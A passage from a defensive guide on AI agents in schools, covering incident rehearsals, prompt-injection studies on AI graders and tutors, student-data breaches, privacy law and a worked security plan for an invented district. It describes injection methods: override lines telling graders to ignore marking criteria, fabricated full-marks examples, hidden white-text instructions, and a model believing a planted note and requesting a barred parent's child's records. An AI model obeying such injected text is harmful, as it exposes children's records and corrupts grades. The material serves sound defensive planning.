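An unannounced audit drill measures how fast people react. A rehearsal lets them practise the parts of the response that the drill leaves out. It needs only a test copy of the assistant, three or four people and an hour. Beforehand, the organiser plants a malicious instruction in the copy's notes, adds a scheduled job that repeats it and leaves one task half finished.

1. For the first ten minutes, the person on duty works from the written procedure to contain the assistant. The manager who owns it is declared unreachable.
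2. The organiser then tries an old token, an outgoing connection and a scheduled run. Any that still works is a containment failure.
3. For the next 20 minutes, the team looks for the planted line, the scheduled job and the unfinished task, and lists the customers whose records the assistant read.
4. In the following 15 minutes, someone writes the first notice to those customers using only what the team knows so far, and someone else finds the phone number of a supplier whose agent received a message.
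5. In the last 15 minutes, the team restarts the copy with reduced access and sends it the hostile email again.

The organiser of a rehearsal records when each step finished and who was waiting for whom. Some rehearsals should start with a false alarm, so that staff also practise establishing that nothing happened and returning the assistant to service.

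## What is different about agents in schools

A school office could run the same assistant as the company in the running example, with parents writing in instead of customers. Prompt injection, permissions, logs and monitors all work the same way there. But students have accounts on many of the school's systems and a reason to manipulate any agent that grades or teaches them. The records describe children, outside companies hold much of the data, and a district may have only a few technical staff.

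### Which agents schools have

The AI that students are known to use at school is mostly chatbots. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports figures from Securly, which sells web filtering and monitoring to schools. Among Securly's customers, ChatGPT accounted for 42% of recorded AI interactions, Securly's own chat tool for 28% and Google's Gemini for 21%. A chatbot that only answers can write a student's essay or give bad advice, but it can't change a grade or email a parent.

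| Type | What it can reach | What it can do | How far it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | The student's questions and work | Usually only answer | Products in use |
| Grader | Answers and marking criteria | Return a score, or write to the gradebook if someone connects it | Products in use |
| Learning-platform assistant | Course material, and possibly submissions and class lists | Create course content, and whatever else the vendor allows | Products on sale |
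| Office assistant | The school's inbox and student records | Send replies | Little public evidence from schools |
| Agentic browser | Anything the signed-in user can open | Click, type and submit as that user | Consumer products, with demonstrations on school platforms |

A buyer can't tell from the word "assistant" whether a product can act. Instructure makes Canvas, a learning platform where teachers post assignments and students hand them in. The product menus on Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* page include IgniteAI and show its assistant generating a course. In August, Google turned on Gemini for many school students in its platform, Google Classroom, according to an Associated Press report in Education Week. Google had previously limited it to students aged 18 or over, and the change affects only schools that allow students to use Gemini. Neither description establishes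 which records the model can read or which tools it can call, so a school has to ask the vendor.

Agentic browsers are web browsers in which a model can carry out tasks for the user. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* lists Comet and Atlas as examples and warns that such browsers may pick up restricted information, such as a class roster. In one demonstration it describes, OpenAI's agent logged in to Canvas, checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment. In another case, which the university reports second-hand, Comet began grading and writing feedback without being asked. These examples come from individual users rather than school-run pilots. A school can have agents acting in its systems without having deployed any, because a student or teacher only has to install a browser.

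### Users who are also attackers

An AI grader is supposed to read whatever students submit, whereas a stranger attacking an AI office assistant can't be sure the assistant will open the email. Students also see their scores and can try again on the next assignment. They talk to each other, so wording that manipulates the grader for one student could soon appear in a whole class's answers.

In schools, the attacker is usually a teenager trying to finish schoolwork on time, not a professional criminal. Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, assumes an attacker who can type into the tutor but can't see its instructions or internal settings. That makes sophisticated attacks less likely, but students can still rephrase a request until it works.

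Many of the legitimate users are children, so relying on users to approve risky actions is a weaker safeguard than it would be in an office. Adults in the approval studies let through many harmful requests, and a ten-year-old is less able to recognize an unusual one. Children may also tell an AI tutor things they have told nobody else, and the logs will contain them.

School records stay sensitive for a long time because a child can't replace a disability record or a date of birth the way a bank replaces a stolen card number. The records also tend to be in other companies' systems. Mangrum (2026) reports in *Canvas is back in the classroom despite security concerns following hack* that experts say it probably isn't feasible for local districts to build their own learning platforms. A district that rents its platform usually can't inspect the harness or install a kernel monitor. Many districts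 are ill-prepared for attackers who use AI, according to a February article listed on Education Week's *Cybersecurity* page.

### Attacks on automatic graders

The most realistic test of injection against graders is *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026). It used 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. Five language models graded every answer against marking criteria, first as written and then with an attack added. The attacker could see only the scores, and had to use the same added text for every question because students rarely know exam questions in advance.

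They tried three attacks. The first used handwritten instructions to ignore the marking criteria and give full marks. In the second, a language model rewrote the instructions over several rounds, keeping whichever version raised practice scores most. The third put 32 invented grading examples before the answer, all with full marks regardless of quality.

The score rose in 56.9% of cases, averaged over all models, subjects and attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the first two attacks more than 90% of the time, and in some subjects those attacks lowered its average score. The invented examples succeeded against it in 20% to 72% of cases, depending on the subject.

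The researchers then tested two defences. One was a warning in the grader's instructions, and the other was PIGuard, the attack detector described earlier. The table shows how often attacks still raised the score.

| Grader's model | Handwritten attack, with warning | Handwritten attack, with PIGuard | Invented examples, with warning | Invented examples, with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
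| GPT-5 mini | 54.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 22.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 4.1% | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.9% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

Any rise in score counted as a success. With PIGuard in place, the invented examples raised scores by an average of 4% to 8.5% of the scale, which could still move a student across a grade boundary. A limit on answer length should stop this attack on short-answer questions, because 32 examples take up far more space than an honest answer, but it would help less with essays.

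The PIGuard columns also assume that each flagged answer gets the score it would have received without the attack, but in a school a teacher would have to regrade it. The published figures imply that PIGuard flagged roughly 0.4% of honest answers. Suppose a district grades 100,000 answers a week and 100 contain an attack. At the 78% detection rate PIGuard had for the invented examples, it would catch 78 of the attacks and also flag about 400 honest answers, so about five in six flagged answers would be honest. A flag therefore gives a teacher reason to read the answer but does not show that the student cheated.

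The warning uses fewer resources and changed ordinary scores by under 1%. It may work better before the student's text than after it. In one small model, a warning placed before the text reduced the model's attention to the attack by 54.5%, compared with about 30% for warnings placed after it. Attention is only an indirect sign of influence, and nobody has shown that the same holds for larger models.

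*GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on seven open models acting as graders, using five sets of questions. One attack added a sentence telling the grader that it was playing a game and had to pretend the answer was correct. This produced the verdict the attacker wanted in 38% to 49% of cases on average, depending on the question set. The other added 20 tokens chosen by a search through the model's internal calculations, and succeeded in 15% to 28% of cases.

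These results are weaker evidence about real students. Four of the five question sets had no student answers, so 42 language models wrote the answers. A student using a commercial grader couldn't run the token search, which requires access to the model's internals. The game sentence also worked best at the very end of the grader's input, where a student normally can't write. On one question set, it succeeded 49% of the time at the end of the input but only 30% of the time directly after the student's answer.

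Li, Filippov and colleagues criticise *GradingAttack* for assuming access that students lack, which is fair for the token search. *GradingAttack* counts how often the grader gives the intended verdict, although they claim that it measures success only by the fall in grading accuracy. Some of its attacks keep overall accuracy steady, so that a routine check won't reveal them, by making the grader mark some correct answers wrong. This would suit someone tampering with a whole class's results more than a student who wants a better grade.

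### Filters for a programming tutor

Students usually want a tutor to give them the finished solution rather than a hint. Maiorano compared filters that try to block such requests, including one he had built for a programming tutor. He tested them on 480 synthetic messages, 369 of them attacks and 111 ordinary questions.

| Filter | Attacks that got through | Ordinary questions blocked | Average delay |
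|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden wordings | 69.7% | 0% | Under 1 millisecond |
| Maiorano's four-layer filter | 46.3% | 0% | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Prompt Guard, default setting | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 milliseconds |
| Prompt Guard, higher threshold | 40.7% | 0% | About 74 milliseconds |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced setting | 0% | 16.2% | 1.5 seconds |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive setting | 2.4% | 0% | About 1.7 seconds |

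Maiorano concludes that a school must trade security against usability and delay, and he rejects NeMo because it blocks too many ordinary questions. But that objection applies only to the balanced and strict settings, since the permissive setting let through 2.4% of attacks and blocked no ordinary questions. With a higher threshold, even Prompt Guard stopped more attacks than his own filter, and it raised no false alarms. His filter is still faster and cheaper. NeMo's delay of 1.7 seconds might be acceptable for a tutor that already takes several seconds to write an answer, although its slowest replies in the balanced setting took over four seconds. That setting also cost $12.50 per thousand messages. The test included only 111 ordinary questions, so a filter that blocked none of them could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 2.7%.

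An attack that gets past the filter may still fail. Maiorano took the 171 attacks his filter had missed and sent them to a tutor running on GPT-4.1. The model provider's own filter rejected 71 of them, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. Software judged the tutor's replies by matching patterns, so it may have missed cases where the tutor gave subtle help. He didn't send the tutor the attacks his filter had caught, so the test can't show how much protection his filter added.

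The largest difference was between languages. Maiorano's filter missed 25.1% of attacks in English and 73.5% in Portuguese, including every Portuguese attempt to give the tutor a new role. A school whose students speak several languages should test a filter in all of them, since students will soon find out which languages get attacks past it.

### How far the results apply to agents with tools

The graders in these studies could only return a score, and Maiorano left out tool permissions and hostile text in outside documents, so the studies don't measure how often a student could get an agent to take an action. They do show that a student's text can change a model's judgement and that common filters miss some attempts to do this.

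That rate could be higher or lower. A wrong score needs one bad output, while stealing a class list may need several correct steps in a row. The rate also depends on the harness, so a school should test the whole product with its own tools connected.

Prompt injection can do more harm through an agent than through a grading tool whose scores a teacher checks. Suppose a teacher asks an agentic browser to grade 30 essays in Canvas, and one essay contains a line in white type telling the agent to copy the other students' grades into its feedback. The agent works in the teacher's session, so Canvas lets it open the gradebook. The student who wrote the essay then reads everyone's grades in the feedback. No email leaves the school, and a firewall would record only ordinary traffic to Canvas. A 1% attack success rate that would be tolerable for the grading tool is therefore too high for this browser.

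### What the Canvas and ETS breaches put at stake

Two large breaches in 2026 hit companies that hold data for many schools at once. Neither is known to have involved an AI agent.

On 29 April, Instructure detected an intruder in Canvas. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector After Canvas Data Breach*, the attacker had used one of the free accounts Instructure offers teachers, and got in again on 7 May through a second weakness. A message from the attacker appeared on the login pages of about 330 institutions, and Instructure took Canvas offline during exam season. The stolen data included names, email addresses, student numbers and private messages, but not passwords.

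The scale of the breach is less certain. National Law Review's *ShinyHunters Hit Instructure + Downs Canvas Learning Management System* (2026) relays a claim by ShinyHunters, a criminal group, that it took data on about 275 million people at 9,000 institutions. The group had a reason to exaggerate. Techzine's *ShinyHunters claims Instructure breach, data from 275M users stolen* also reports a figure of almost 15,000 institutions from the group's leak site.

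The second breach was at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs California's state tests. Someone used a stolen login to copy files from a file-transfer site between 22 May and 18 September, as CBS News reports in *California state testing data breach may impact millions of students, officials say*. California has 5.7 million public-school students. The files also covered former students, some of whom had left the state's schools as long ago as 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers steal personal data of millions of California students in massive breach* (2026). The records included students' disabilities, country of origin and English-learner status, and LAist's *Data breach exposes California student information* (2026) reports that they also showed whether a student was homeless.

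ETS discovered the theft on 25 September, 126 days after it began. School districts learned of it a week later, and families began to hear on 16 October. Anton Dahbura, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, asked why access limits and monitoring had failed for months to stop the use of one stolen login. A school should ask the same about any credential it gives an agent, because a hijacked agent with an unrestricted login to a similar data store could copy just as much.

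These breaches also show how little a school can do once a vendor loses its data. Cal OES's *ShinyHunters Compromise of Canvas LMS* calls the Canvas case a "one-to-many attack" because one intrusion reached thousands of campuses. Instructure said it had reached an agreement with the attacker and received digital confirmation that the data had been destroyed. PowerSchool, which keeps student records for many US districts, was breached in December 2024 by a hacker who needed only one employee's password. The company paid the hacker and got a video that appeared to show the data being deleted. But experts in NBC News' *Student data hack is largest breach of American children's personal information ever* point out that nobody can rule out another copy.

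Techzine reports that Instructure replaced its application keys after the breach, so customers had to re-authorise every program that connects to Canvas. A school that had connected agents to Canvas would need a list of those agents, and could use the interruption to drop any it no longer wanted.

### Privacy law, permissions and logs

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) restricts who schools can share student records with. A school normally needs written consent from a parent, or from the student once they turn 18 or enter college. It can share records with a vendor without consent if the vendor does work that school staff would otherwise do, uses the records under the school's direct control, and doesn't pass them on without authority. The school must also use reasonable methods to limit each recipient to records in which they have a legitimate educational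 interest. A school would struggle to meet that duty if its agent could search every student's file to answer one parent's question.

FERPA also affects logs. It covers records that relate directly to a student and that a school, or someone acting for it, maintains. An AI tutor's conversation log under a student's name will often meet that description, so parents may have a right to inspect it. The school can't delete a record while a request to see it is pending, so a system that deletes logs automatically after 30 days needs a way to make exceptions. FERPA also requires schools to record many disclosures of student data, but not disclosures to school officials or to vendors that qualify as school officials. A school that wants to know which records such a vendor's agent opened therefore has to require that log itself.

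The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies that collect personal information online from children under 13. They generally need a parent's consent to collect it, although the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, allows a school to consent for parents if the company uses the data only for education. Amendments from 2025 require a written retention policy and forbid companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. Most companies had to comply by April 2026. A vendor therefore can't keep every child's conversations forever because they might help investigate an attack.

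The European Union's AI Act classes four uses in education as high-risk: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating during tests. An agent that grades students' work will usually fall under the second use, as will a tutor that evaluates students to steer their learning. A tutor that only explains fractions probably won't. A system that only does a narrow preparatory task can be exempt, unless it profiles people. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, but a separate ban on inferring students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from faces, voices and other biometric data, so it wouldn't normally apply to software that scans typed messages.

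### Microsoft's agreement with the teachers' union

In September, Microsoft agreed to standards for AI in schools with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest US teachers' union. According to the Associated Press, the agreement is legally binding and requires third-party audits. Microsoft promises not to train AI systems on student or educator data, with a narrow exception for data that could help protect students. It also promises not to sell the data or use it for advertising or product development. It will explain to families in plain language how its tools work, and won't offer features designed to make students emotionally dependent. Microsoft planned to apply the standards from 1 November to every school it has a contract with.

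Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, expects this to help small districts, which have had less power than large ones to negotiate with technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were discussing similar agreements. Google, the largest supplier of education technology to US schools, hadn't said whether it would offer one. The union has a stake in the matter, since its training academy for teachers started with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

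The reported terms mostly concern what Microsoft does with data. They don't cover how well its products must resist injection, or which records an agent may open for a given task. An auditor could find that Microsoft had kept every promise even though a school's own assistant had sent one family's record to another. Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, a non-profit for children's online safety, fears that schools will take good privacy terms as a reason to use a product without asking whether it belongs in a classroom.

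### Pausing students' use or supervising it

At the start of the school year, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced one-year pauses on students' use of AI. New York's pause covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's extends through high school. Both districts plan to audit their AI tools and technology contracts during the pauses.

The case for a year's pause is that schools have connected these tools faster than anyone has checked them. Children can't judge the risks themselves, leaked records can't be taken back, and districts can negotiate better terms before their lessons depend on a product. A year is also long enough to find out what data each tool holds.

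The case for supervised use is that a pause doesn't stop students from using a chatbot or an agentic browser at home, where the school has no filter and no teacher sees the conversation. A pause also delays the help a good AI tutor could give, and leaves teachers with less experience of how students misuse one.

Much of this argument is about learning, which security evidence can't settle. The reported pauses cover students, but the agents with the widest access would usually belong to staff. A tutor that sees only one student's questions and has no tools can do limited damage, so supervised use seems reasonable. A district should pause any assistant that can open records or change grades, whoever uses it, until the district has checked its permissions. The planned audits could therefore do more for security than the pauses.

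### Monitoring what students write

Schools also use software to monitor students' conversations with AI. Securly, which sells such software, analysed nearly 1.2 million interactions in more than 1,300 districts between December 2025 and February 2026. By its count, about 20% involved cheating, self-harm, bullying or other problems, and 2% suggested possible violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. Securly has a commercial interest in these figures, and Klein's article gives no error rate.

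The categories are also hard to reconcile. Securly reports that 95% of the requests its tool turned away were attempts to get schoolwork done. If the requests it turned away are the 20%, the rest of them make up only 1% of all interactions, which is less than the 2% it calls potentially unsafe. The two figures may come from separate counts. Securly flagged a smaller share of students' web searches, 0.4%, as potentially unsafe. Its chief executive said it was too early to explain the difference, but that the company had refined its search monitoring for years while its work on AI conversations was new. False alarms could therefore account for some of the difference.

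Even so, monitoring can find children in danger. One student asked a chatbot for help drafting an email to tell their mother about suicidal thoughts. Another searched for the nerves in the forearm and then asked an AI tool how to commit suicide. Securly normally hides students' identities, but it revealed both students' identities to district officials. There also seem to be few enough alerts for a trained person to read each one. About 24,000 potentially unsafe interactions across 1,300 districts in twelve weeks is an average of 18 per district, though large districts would have many more.

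False alerts lead staff to read the private messages of children who are not in danger. If one alert in 20 concerns a child in danger, staff read 19 other private conversations to find that child, and many parents would accept this. They might not accept one in 2,000, and students who know that adults are reading may stop asking for help. A school can't tell how often its system is wrong without an error rate, so it should ask the vendor for one and keep its own count of how many alerts proved justified.

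Stored alerts could also leak. The Education Week page reports a possible breach of P3 Global Intel, a platform with an anonymous safety tip line, that may have exposed information about students at more than 30,000 schools. A leak of children's most worrying messages, with their names attached, would be at least as harmful. The case for monitoring is strongest for signs of immediate danger, with a trained person reviewing each alert and the school keeping it only briefly. The case is much weaker for homework requests, because the tool has already declined to write the essay and the school has little reason to store the student's name.

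## A worked security plan for one school district

This example uses an invented district with 12,000 students and three technical staff. The district plans to rent an AI agent that answers families' messages, looks up attendance and drafts replies. Families send about 400 messages a day over a 180-day school year. The vendor runs the agent on its own servers, so the district can set permissions and read logs but can't inspect the harness.

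The same three people look after every laptop and network in the district, and probably none of them is a security specialist. One in three districts reports having no dedicated cybersecurity staff, according to *AI for Good*, a guide from CoSN, an association of school technology leaders. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026*, a survey of 607 such leaders, found that 65% lacked a dedicated cybersecurity budget. Only 36% could explain the term "agentic AI", and 25% had never heard it. Three busy people can't keep up many safeguards that need daily attention, so the plan relies mostly on limits that someone sets once.

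### What the agent may read

Attendance records show where a child is on a given day, though they seem less sensitive than health records. The most dangerous person writing to this agent could be an adult whom a court has ordered to stay away from a child. Other likely attackers are students who want an absence excused and strangers who want a list of names. The agent could also send one family's record to another by mistake.

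The district gives the agent its public information, such as term dates and bus times, and one lookup tool. The tool returns "present", "late" or "absent" for each day of the current year, and only for children linked to the parent who has signed in. It leaves out the reason for an absence, because "medical" or "suspended" would reveal much more than attendance. The agent keeps no notes between conversations.

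The district rejected a read-only login to the whole student information system. It would have been quicker to set up, but any message that fooled the model could then have exposed every student's file.

### How a parent proves who they are

A parent signs in to the district's existing parent portal with a password and a one-time code sent to a phone number already on file. Ordinary code then passes the children's student numbers to the lookup tool. The model can't change those numbers, so nothing in a message can add another child to the lookup.

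This is stricter than federal guidance suggests for attendance. The U.S. Department of Education's *Identity Authentication Best Practices* (2014) gives a username and a secret PIN as an example of reasonable protection for attendance records, though perhaps not for health records. The district adds the code because the attacker in the court-order case may know the family's passwords. The agent can't change the phone number on file, and a parent who needs to change it must bring identification to the school office.

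The same guidance recommends being equally sure of a person's identity on every channel. If someone emails to ask for attendance records, the agent replies with a link to the portal, and a clerk who gets the request by phone has to check the caller's identity just as carefully.

The district rejected using a name and date of birth to verify identity because relatives and classmates often know both. AACRAO's *Ask the FERPA Professor* (2024), an advice column from an association of college registrars, judged that a college using them for password resets was not complying with federal student-records law.

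### Which replies a person approves

The district expects the 400 daily messages to divide roughly as follows. These shares are guesses, and the district will replace them with real counts after a pilot.

| Message | Number a day | What the agent does | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 240 | Chooses one of 40 prepared answers, which ordinary code sends | None |
| Attendance question from a signed-in parent | 100 | Requests the lookup; code puts the result into a fixed template and posts it in the portal | None |
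| Anything else | 60 | Drafts a reply | A school clerk reads, edits and sends it |

The model writes none of the text in the two automatic kinds of reply, so a hostile message could trigger the wrong prepared answer, but it couldn't add a false statement or another child's record.

The plan does not require a person to approve every reply, because that would take too long. Reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 33 seconds per request with the best display. At that speed, approving 400 replies would take about three hours and 40 minutes a day, while approving 60 takes 33 minutes, shared among the schools' clerks. Approving every reply would also make approval fatigue more likely.

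### What the agent can't do at all

The agent cannot change records, open web pages, run code, send attachments or write to anyone except the person who wrote in. The district removes these abilities from the product or from the agent's account, because an instruction not to use them would depend on the model's judgement.

The district decided not to let the agent record absences that parents report. This gives up a real convenience, since many parents write to report absences. But a student who knew a parent's password could excuse their own absence, and the school would have no reason to call home. Instead, the agent puts these messages in a queue, and a clerk records the absence.

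### What the vendor must log and hand over

For every message, the vendor must record who was signed in, which tools the model requested, the result of each check, what was sent and which version was running. A copy goes to the district's own storage every night. The vendor keeps message texts for 30 days, or longer if an alert or a parent's request to see a record is open. It keeps the other fields for 12 months.

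The district rejected a vendor dashboard with 90 days of history because that could be too short. SecurityWeek's *PowerSchool Portal Compromised Months Before Massive Data Breach* describes how someone used a stolen login to enter PowerSchool's support portal in August and September 2024. The same login was used again for the large theft that December. Investigators couldn't establish whether the earlier visitor had reached student data, because the available logs "did not go back far enough".

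The contract has to require these logs, because general standards may not. The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, which apply in England, call for products to log prompts and responses and to alert a named member of staff to safeguarding concerns. But those provisions apply only to products that learners use, so they wouldn't cover an agent for parents. The contract should also state who owns the logs. Education Week (2026) reports a requirement that all chat logs remain the district's exclusive property.

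### Who reads alerts

One named technician reads the alerts at 10 am and 2 pm, and a second covers absences. Whoever is on duty can handle 10 alerts a day, so the monitor can flag at most 10 of the 400 daily messages, or 2.5%. If each alert takes four minutes, the work takes 40 minutes a day and 120 hours a year, or about three working weeks, which a vendor's price won't include.

The alert limit rules out some detectors. Prompt Guard's default setting, for example, would produce about 14 alerts a day here at the 3.6% rate Maiorano measured. Rates from other tests may not hold for families' messages, so the district runs the vendor's monitor for ten school days without acting on its flags. The district accepts the monitor only if it flags at most 100 of about 4,000 real messages.

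Outside school hours nobody reads alerts, so the agent sends only prepared general answers. Attendance questions and drafts wait until morning.

The plan rules out sending alerts to the technical team's shared mailbox, because OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal went unread for almost 36 hours in a similar mailbox.

### Who can switch the agent off

Any of the three technical staff or the district's front office manager can pause the agent without asking permission, but only the technology director can restart it. Staff can pause it from the vendor's control panel or by revoking its access in the student information system. Revoking access works even if the vendor's service is down or controlled by an attacker.

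The district rejected the option of calling the vendor's help desk because it would have to wait in line with the vendor's other customers, possibly during an attack on all of them.

### The numbers for a year

The agent handles 400 × 180 = 72,000 messages a year. Suppose one in 1,000 is hostile, which makes 72, and that each has an independent 1% chance of getting the model to follow it. By the repeated-attempt formula, the chance of at least one success in the year is

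1 − 0.99^72 ≈ 52%

Both inputs are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If one message in 10,000 is hostile, the chance falls to about 7%, and if one in 100 is hostile, it is over 99%. The district can't measure the true share in advance, so it plans for a year in which at least one hostile message fools the model.

Suppose the agent started with permission to look up any student and email the result. Removing the district-wide lookup greatly reduces what a fooled model can do, though it doesn't make the model harder to fool.

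| Lookup permission | Chance that the model follows at least one hostile message | Most students whose attendance one success could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Any student | 52% | 12,000 |
| Only the signed-in parent's children | 52% | That parent's own children |
| None | 52% | 0 |

There would be an average of 0.72 successful attacks a year. In the worst case, if attackers took everything they could reach each time, the first arrangement would expose an average of 8,640 student records a year. Under the second arrangement, anyone who hasn't signed in gets nothing, and a signed-in parent gets only what the portal already shows. Removing the lookup would add little security, and clerks would have to answer 100 more questions a day.

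Most of the monitor's alerts will be false. If it flags 2.5% of messages and catches 90% of hostile ones, the technician will read 1,800 alerts a year, of which about 65, or roughly one in 28, will be real. That is often enough to give the technician a reason to keep reading them.

### One hostile message

A court has barred a man from contact with his daughter, Lena, and he wants to know which days she is at school. He emails the district from a new account in her mother's name and asks about Friday's bus. Below the question, in white type, he adds that the front office has already verified the sender and that the reply should include Lena's attendance for the past month.

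1. At 9:12 the vendor's injection detector scans the email and doesn't flag it. The hidden text reads like an ordinary office note. **This safeguard has failed.**
2. The harness starts a run. The message came by email, so no parent has signed in and the lookup tool has no student numbers to use.
3. The model believes the note and requests Lena's attendance. The per-call policy refuses because nobody has signed in, and the refusal raises an alert.
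4. The model then drafts a reply about the bus, with a note asking the clerk to attach the attendance of a "verified parent".
5. At 9:40 a clerk opens the draft. Ordinary code has put a line above it stating that the sender has not signed in, and has made the white text visible. She deletes the note, answers the bus question from the public timetable and adds a link to the portal.
6. At 10:00 the technician reads the alert, blocks the address and searches the log for similar wording. The school phones Lena's mother on the number it already has.
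7. The technician adds the email to the messages the district uses to test each new version.

The weakest point is step 5. The agent has no access to Lena's record at this stage, but the clerk does, and the limits on the agent wouldn't stop her from looking it up and sending it herself. The district therefore forbids clerks to email any record and has them practise with messages like this one.

### Agentic browsers on staff computers

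These limits apply only to the agent the district rents, not to an agentic browser that a clerk installs herself. The University of Missouri System warns that such agents need almost full access to the user's browser, computer and cloud files.

The district blocks such browsers on every device it manages. Plymouth-Canton Community Schools has told staff and students not to use Atlas or Comet for school business, because it has no data agreement with their makers and because hidden instructions on a web page could hijack the browsers. Its students must sign in to a version of Chrome that the district manages, even on their own devices.

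The district decided against allowing agentic browsers under central management. In IT Brew's *With AI browsers, IT pros consider a severe strategy* (2025), Opera's head of security argues for allowing them, because they use the same underlying technology as ordinary browsers, which IT departments can fully manage. He says organisations should weigh the risks against the time saved. A company with a security team might reasonably agree, but three people who already have an agent to watch would struggle to keep up with a second kind.

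Requiring Chrome isn't enough, because Google has been adding agent features to it. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* reports a flaw that let a browser extension hijack Chrome's Gemini side panel, and says Chrome is much harder to restrict than Comet or Atlas. The company sells a competing browser, but the difficulty is real. The district therefore turns off agent features in its managed Chrome settings and checks those settings after each update. It also lets staff open student records only from managed devices.

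Some AI use will still escape these controls. THE Journal's *Shadow AI Is Quietly Becoming K–12's Biggest Cybersecurity Risk* argues that schools can't realistically block every AI tool, and recommends finding out what people already use and publishing a list of approved tools. The district also can't control a parent's own browser, but through the portal that browser can reach only that family's records.

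### Questions for the vendor

Only 56% of districts in CoSN's survey require vendors to provide information about the safety of their products. Instead of writing its own questions, a small district can use the K-12 Community Vendor Assessment Tool, a free questionnaire that a vendor fills in before a purchase. It covers which districts the vendor has served, whether it has suffered a cyberattack and whether data leaves the United States, according to Government Technology's *CoSN Unveils Free Tools for AI and Procurement Decisions*.

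Questions about agents come from CITE's *AI Implementation Reference Guide for IT Teams*, published by an association for school technology staff in California:

- What actions can the tool take on a user's behalf, and where do they stop?
- Does it keep credentials or access to district systems between sessions?
- Can administrators log, review and reverse its actions?
- Can the district restrict those actions by role?
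- Does the vendor give notice before major changes?

CITE's *AI Implementation Checklist Companion Guide* helps staff judge the answers. It treats access that nobody can revoke between sessions as a warning sign and advises districts not to rely on verbal assurances. It also recommends limiting agent features to staff until the district has verified the controls. The invented district therefore has the agent write drafts only for clerks during its first month.

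The short version of CITE's *AI Tool Evaluation*, which is for districts without a full IT team, leaves out all the questions about autonomous actions. A district this size that used it alone could approve an agent without learning what the agent can do. Its advice to pause if a vendor can't answer a question, and to document the answer, is sound.

None of the three CITE guides mentions prompt injection, so the district also asks each vendor what share of adaptive attacks succeeded against this product with these tools connected, after how many attempts, and on which version. A vendor that gives only a benchmark score for the underlying model has not answered the question.

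The district should ask its current vendors the same questions. *The AI Toolkit for K-12 Education* warns that companies add AI to existing products without always telling customers. Noguera and Irfan (2026), in *Don’t Sign an AI Contract for Your District Without Asking These Questions*, recommend questioning vendors before renewing a contract, as well as before signing the first one.

### Help from outside

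Many districts lack the expertise to vet AI, and each is largely left to do it alone. An Allentown district official told Education Week that state guidance on vetting AI would help greatly, even though her district has built its own capacity.

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) used to give schools free cybersecurity support with federal money. That funding has ended, and districts now pay a membership fee (Prothero, 2026, *Why AI Is a Big Problem for School Cybersecurity*). The fee depends on a district's budget. Districts in Alaska, Connecticut, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, New Jersey, Oregon, Texas and Vermont pay nothing extra because their states have joined.

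The invented district joins MS-ISAC for warnings about new attacks and asks its county education office to review the contract. It also agrees with two neighbouring districts to share vendors' answers and test messages, provided the contracts allow it. If all three rent the same agent and one catches an attack, the other two can test for it the same day. For its yearly rehearsal, the district follows CoSN's suggestion to have a chatbot draft the scenario, after removing confidential details from its response plan.

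Outside help can't replace someone inside the district who knows what the agent is allowed to do. An MS-ISAC analyst wouldn't know that the district's agent shouldn't be able to look up 30 students in one conversation.

### The acceptance list

The technology director signs this list before families can use the agent. A vendor's written statement counts as evidence only where the list calls for a document.

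| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent reads only the signed-in parent's children's attendance | Staff sign in as an invented parent and directly request another invented student's record; the log shows the refusal |
| Nobody gets a record without proving their identity | Test requests by email, phone and portal all fail |
| The agent can't change records, browse or send attachments | The vendor's full tool list, checked against the permissions of the agent's account |
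| Automatic replies contain no text from the model | Staff read the code or settings that fill the templates, and check 50 test replies |
| The monitor flags no more than 2.5% of messages | A count from ten school days of real messages |
| The product has faced adaptive attacks | A report with the number of attempts, the successes and the version tested |
| The live system contains an attack | An outsider makes 300 varied attempts to get a decoy student's record, and none succeeds |
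| The district can investigate without the vendor | A technician reconstructs one reply from the district's own copy of the log |
| Logs last 12 months | The contract clause, and a yearly check that the oldest entries still open |
| The agent stops quickly | The office manager stops it within five minutes, without the vendor's help |
| The vendor reports incidents by phone within 24 hours | The contract clause, and one test call to the named person |
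| New versions don't arrive unannounced | A clause requiring 14 days' notice, and the results of the district's test messages on the new version |
| Staff computers have no agentic browsers | An inventory of managed devices, and a failed attempt to install one |
| Someone is responsible | The names of the owner and deputy, and the date of the next review |

The 300 attempts are the most expensive item. That number is enough to rule out a success rate above about 1% for attacks like those tried. The three neighbouring districts could share the cost, or a local college's computing department might run the attempts under a written agreement. If nobody can run them, the district should keep the agent in its drafts-only stage.

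### When to pause the agent and when to withdraw it

The people with access to the switches pause the agent, without a meeting, if any of these happens:

- A record reaches the wrong person, or a decoy record appears in any reply.
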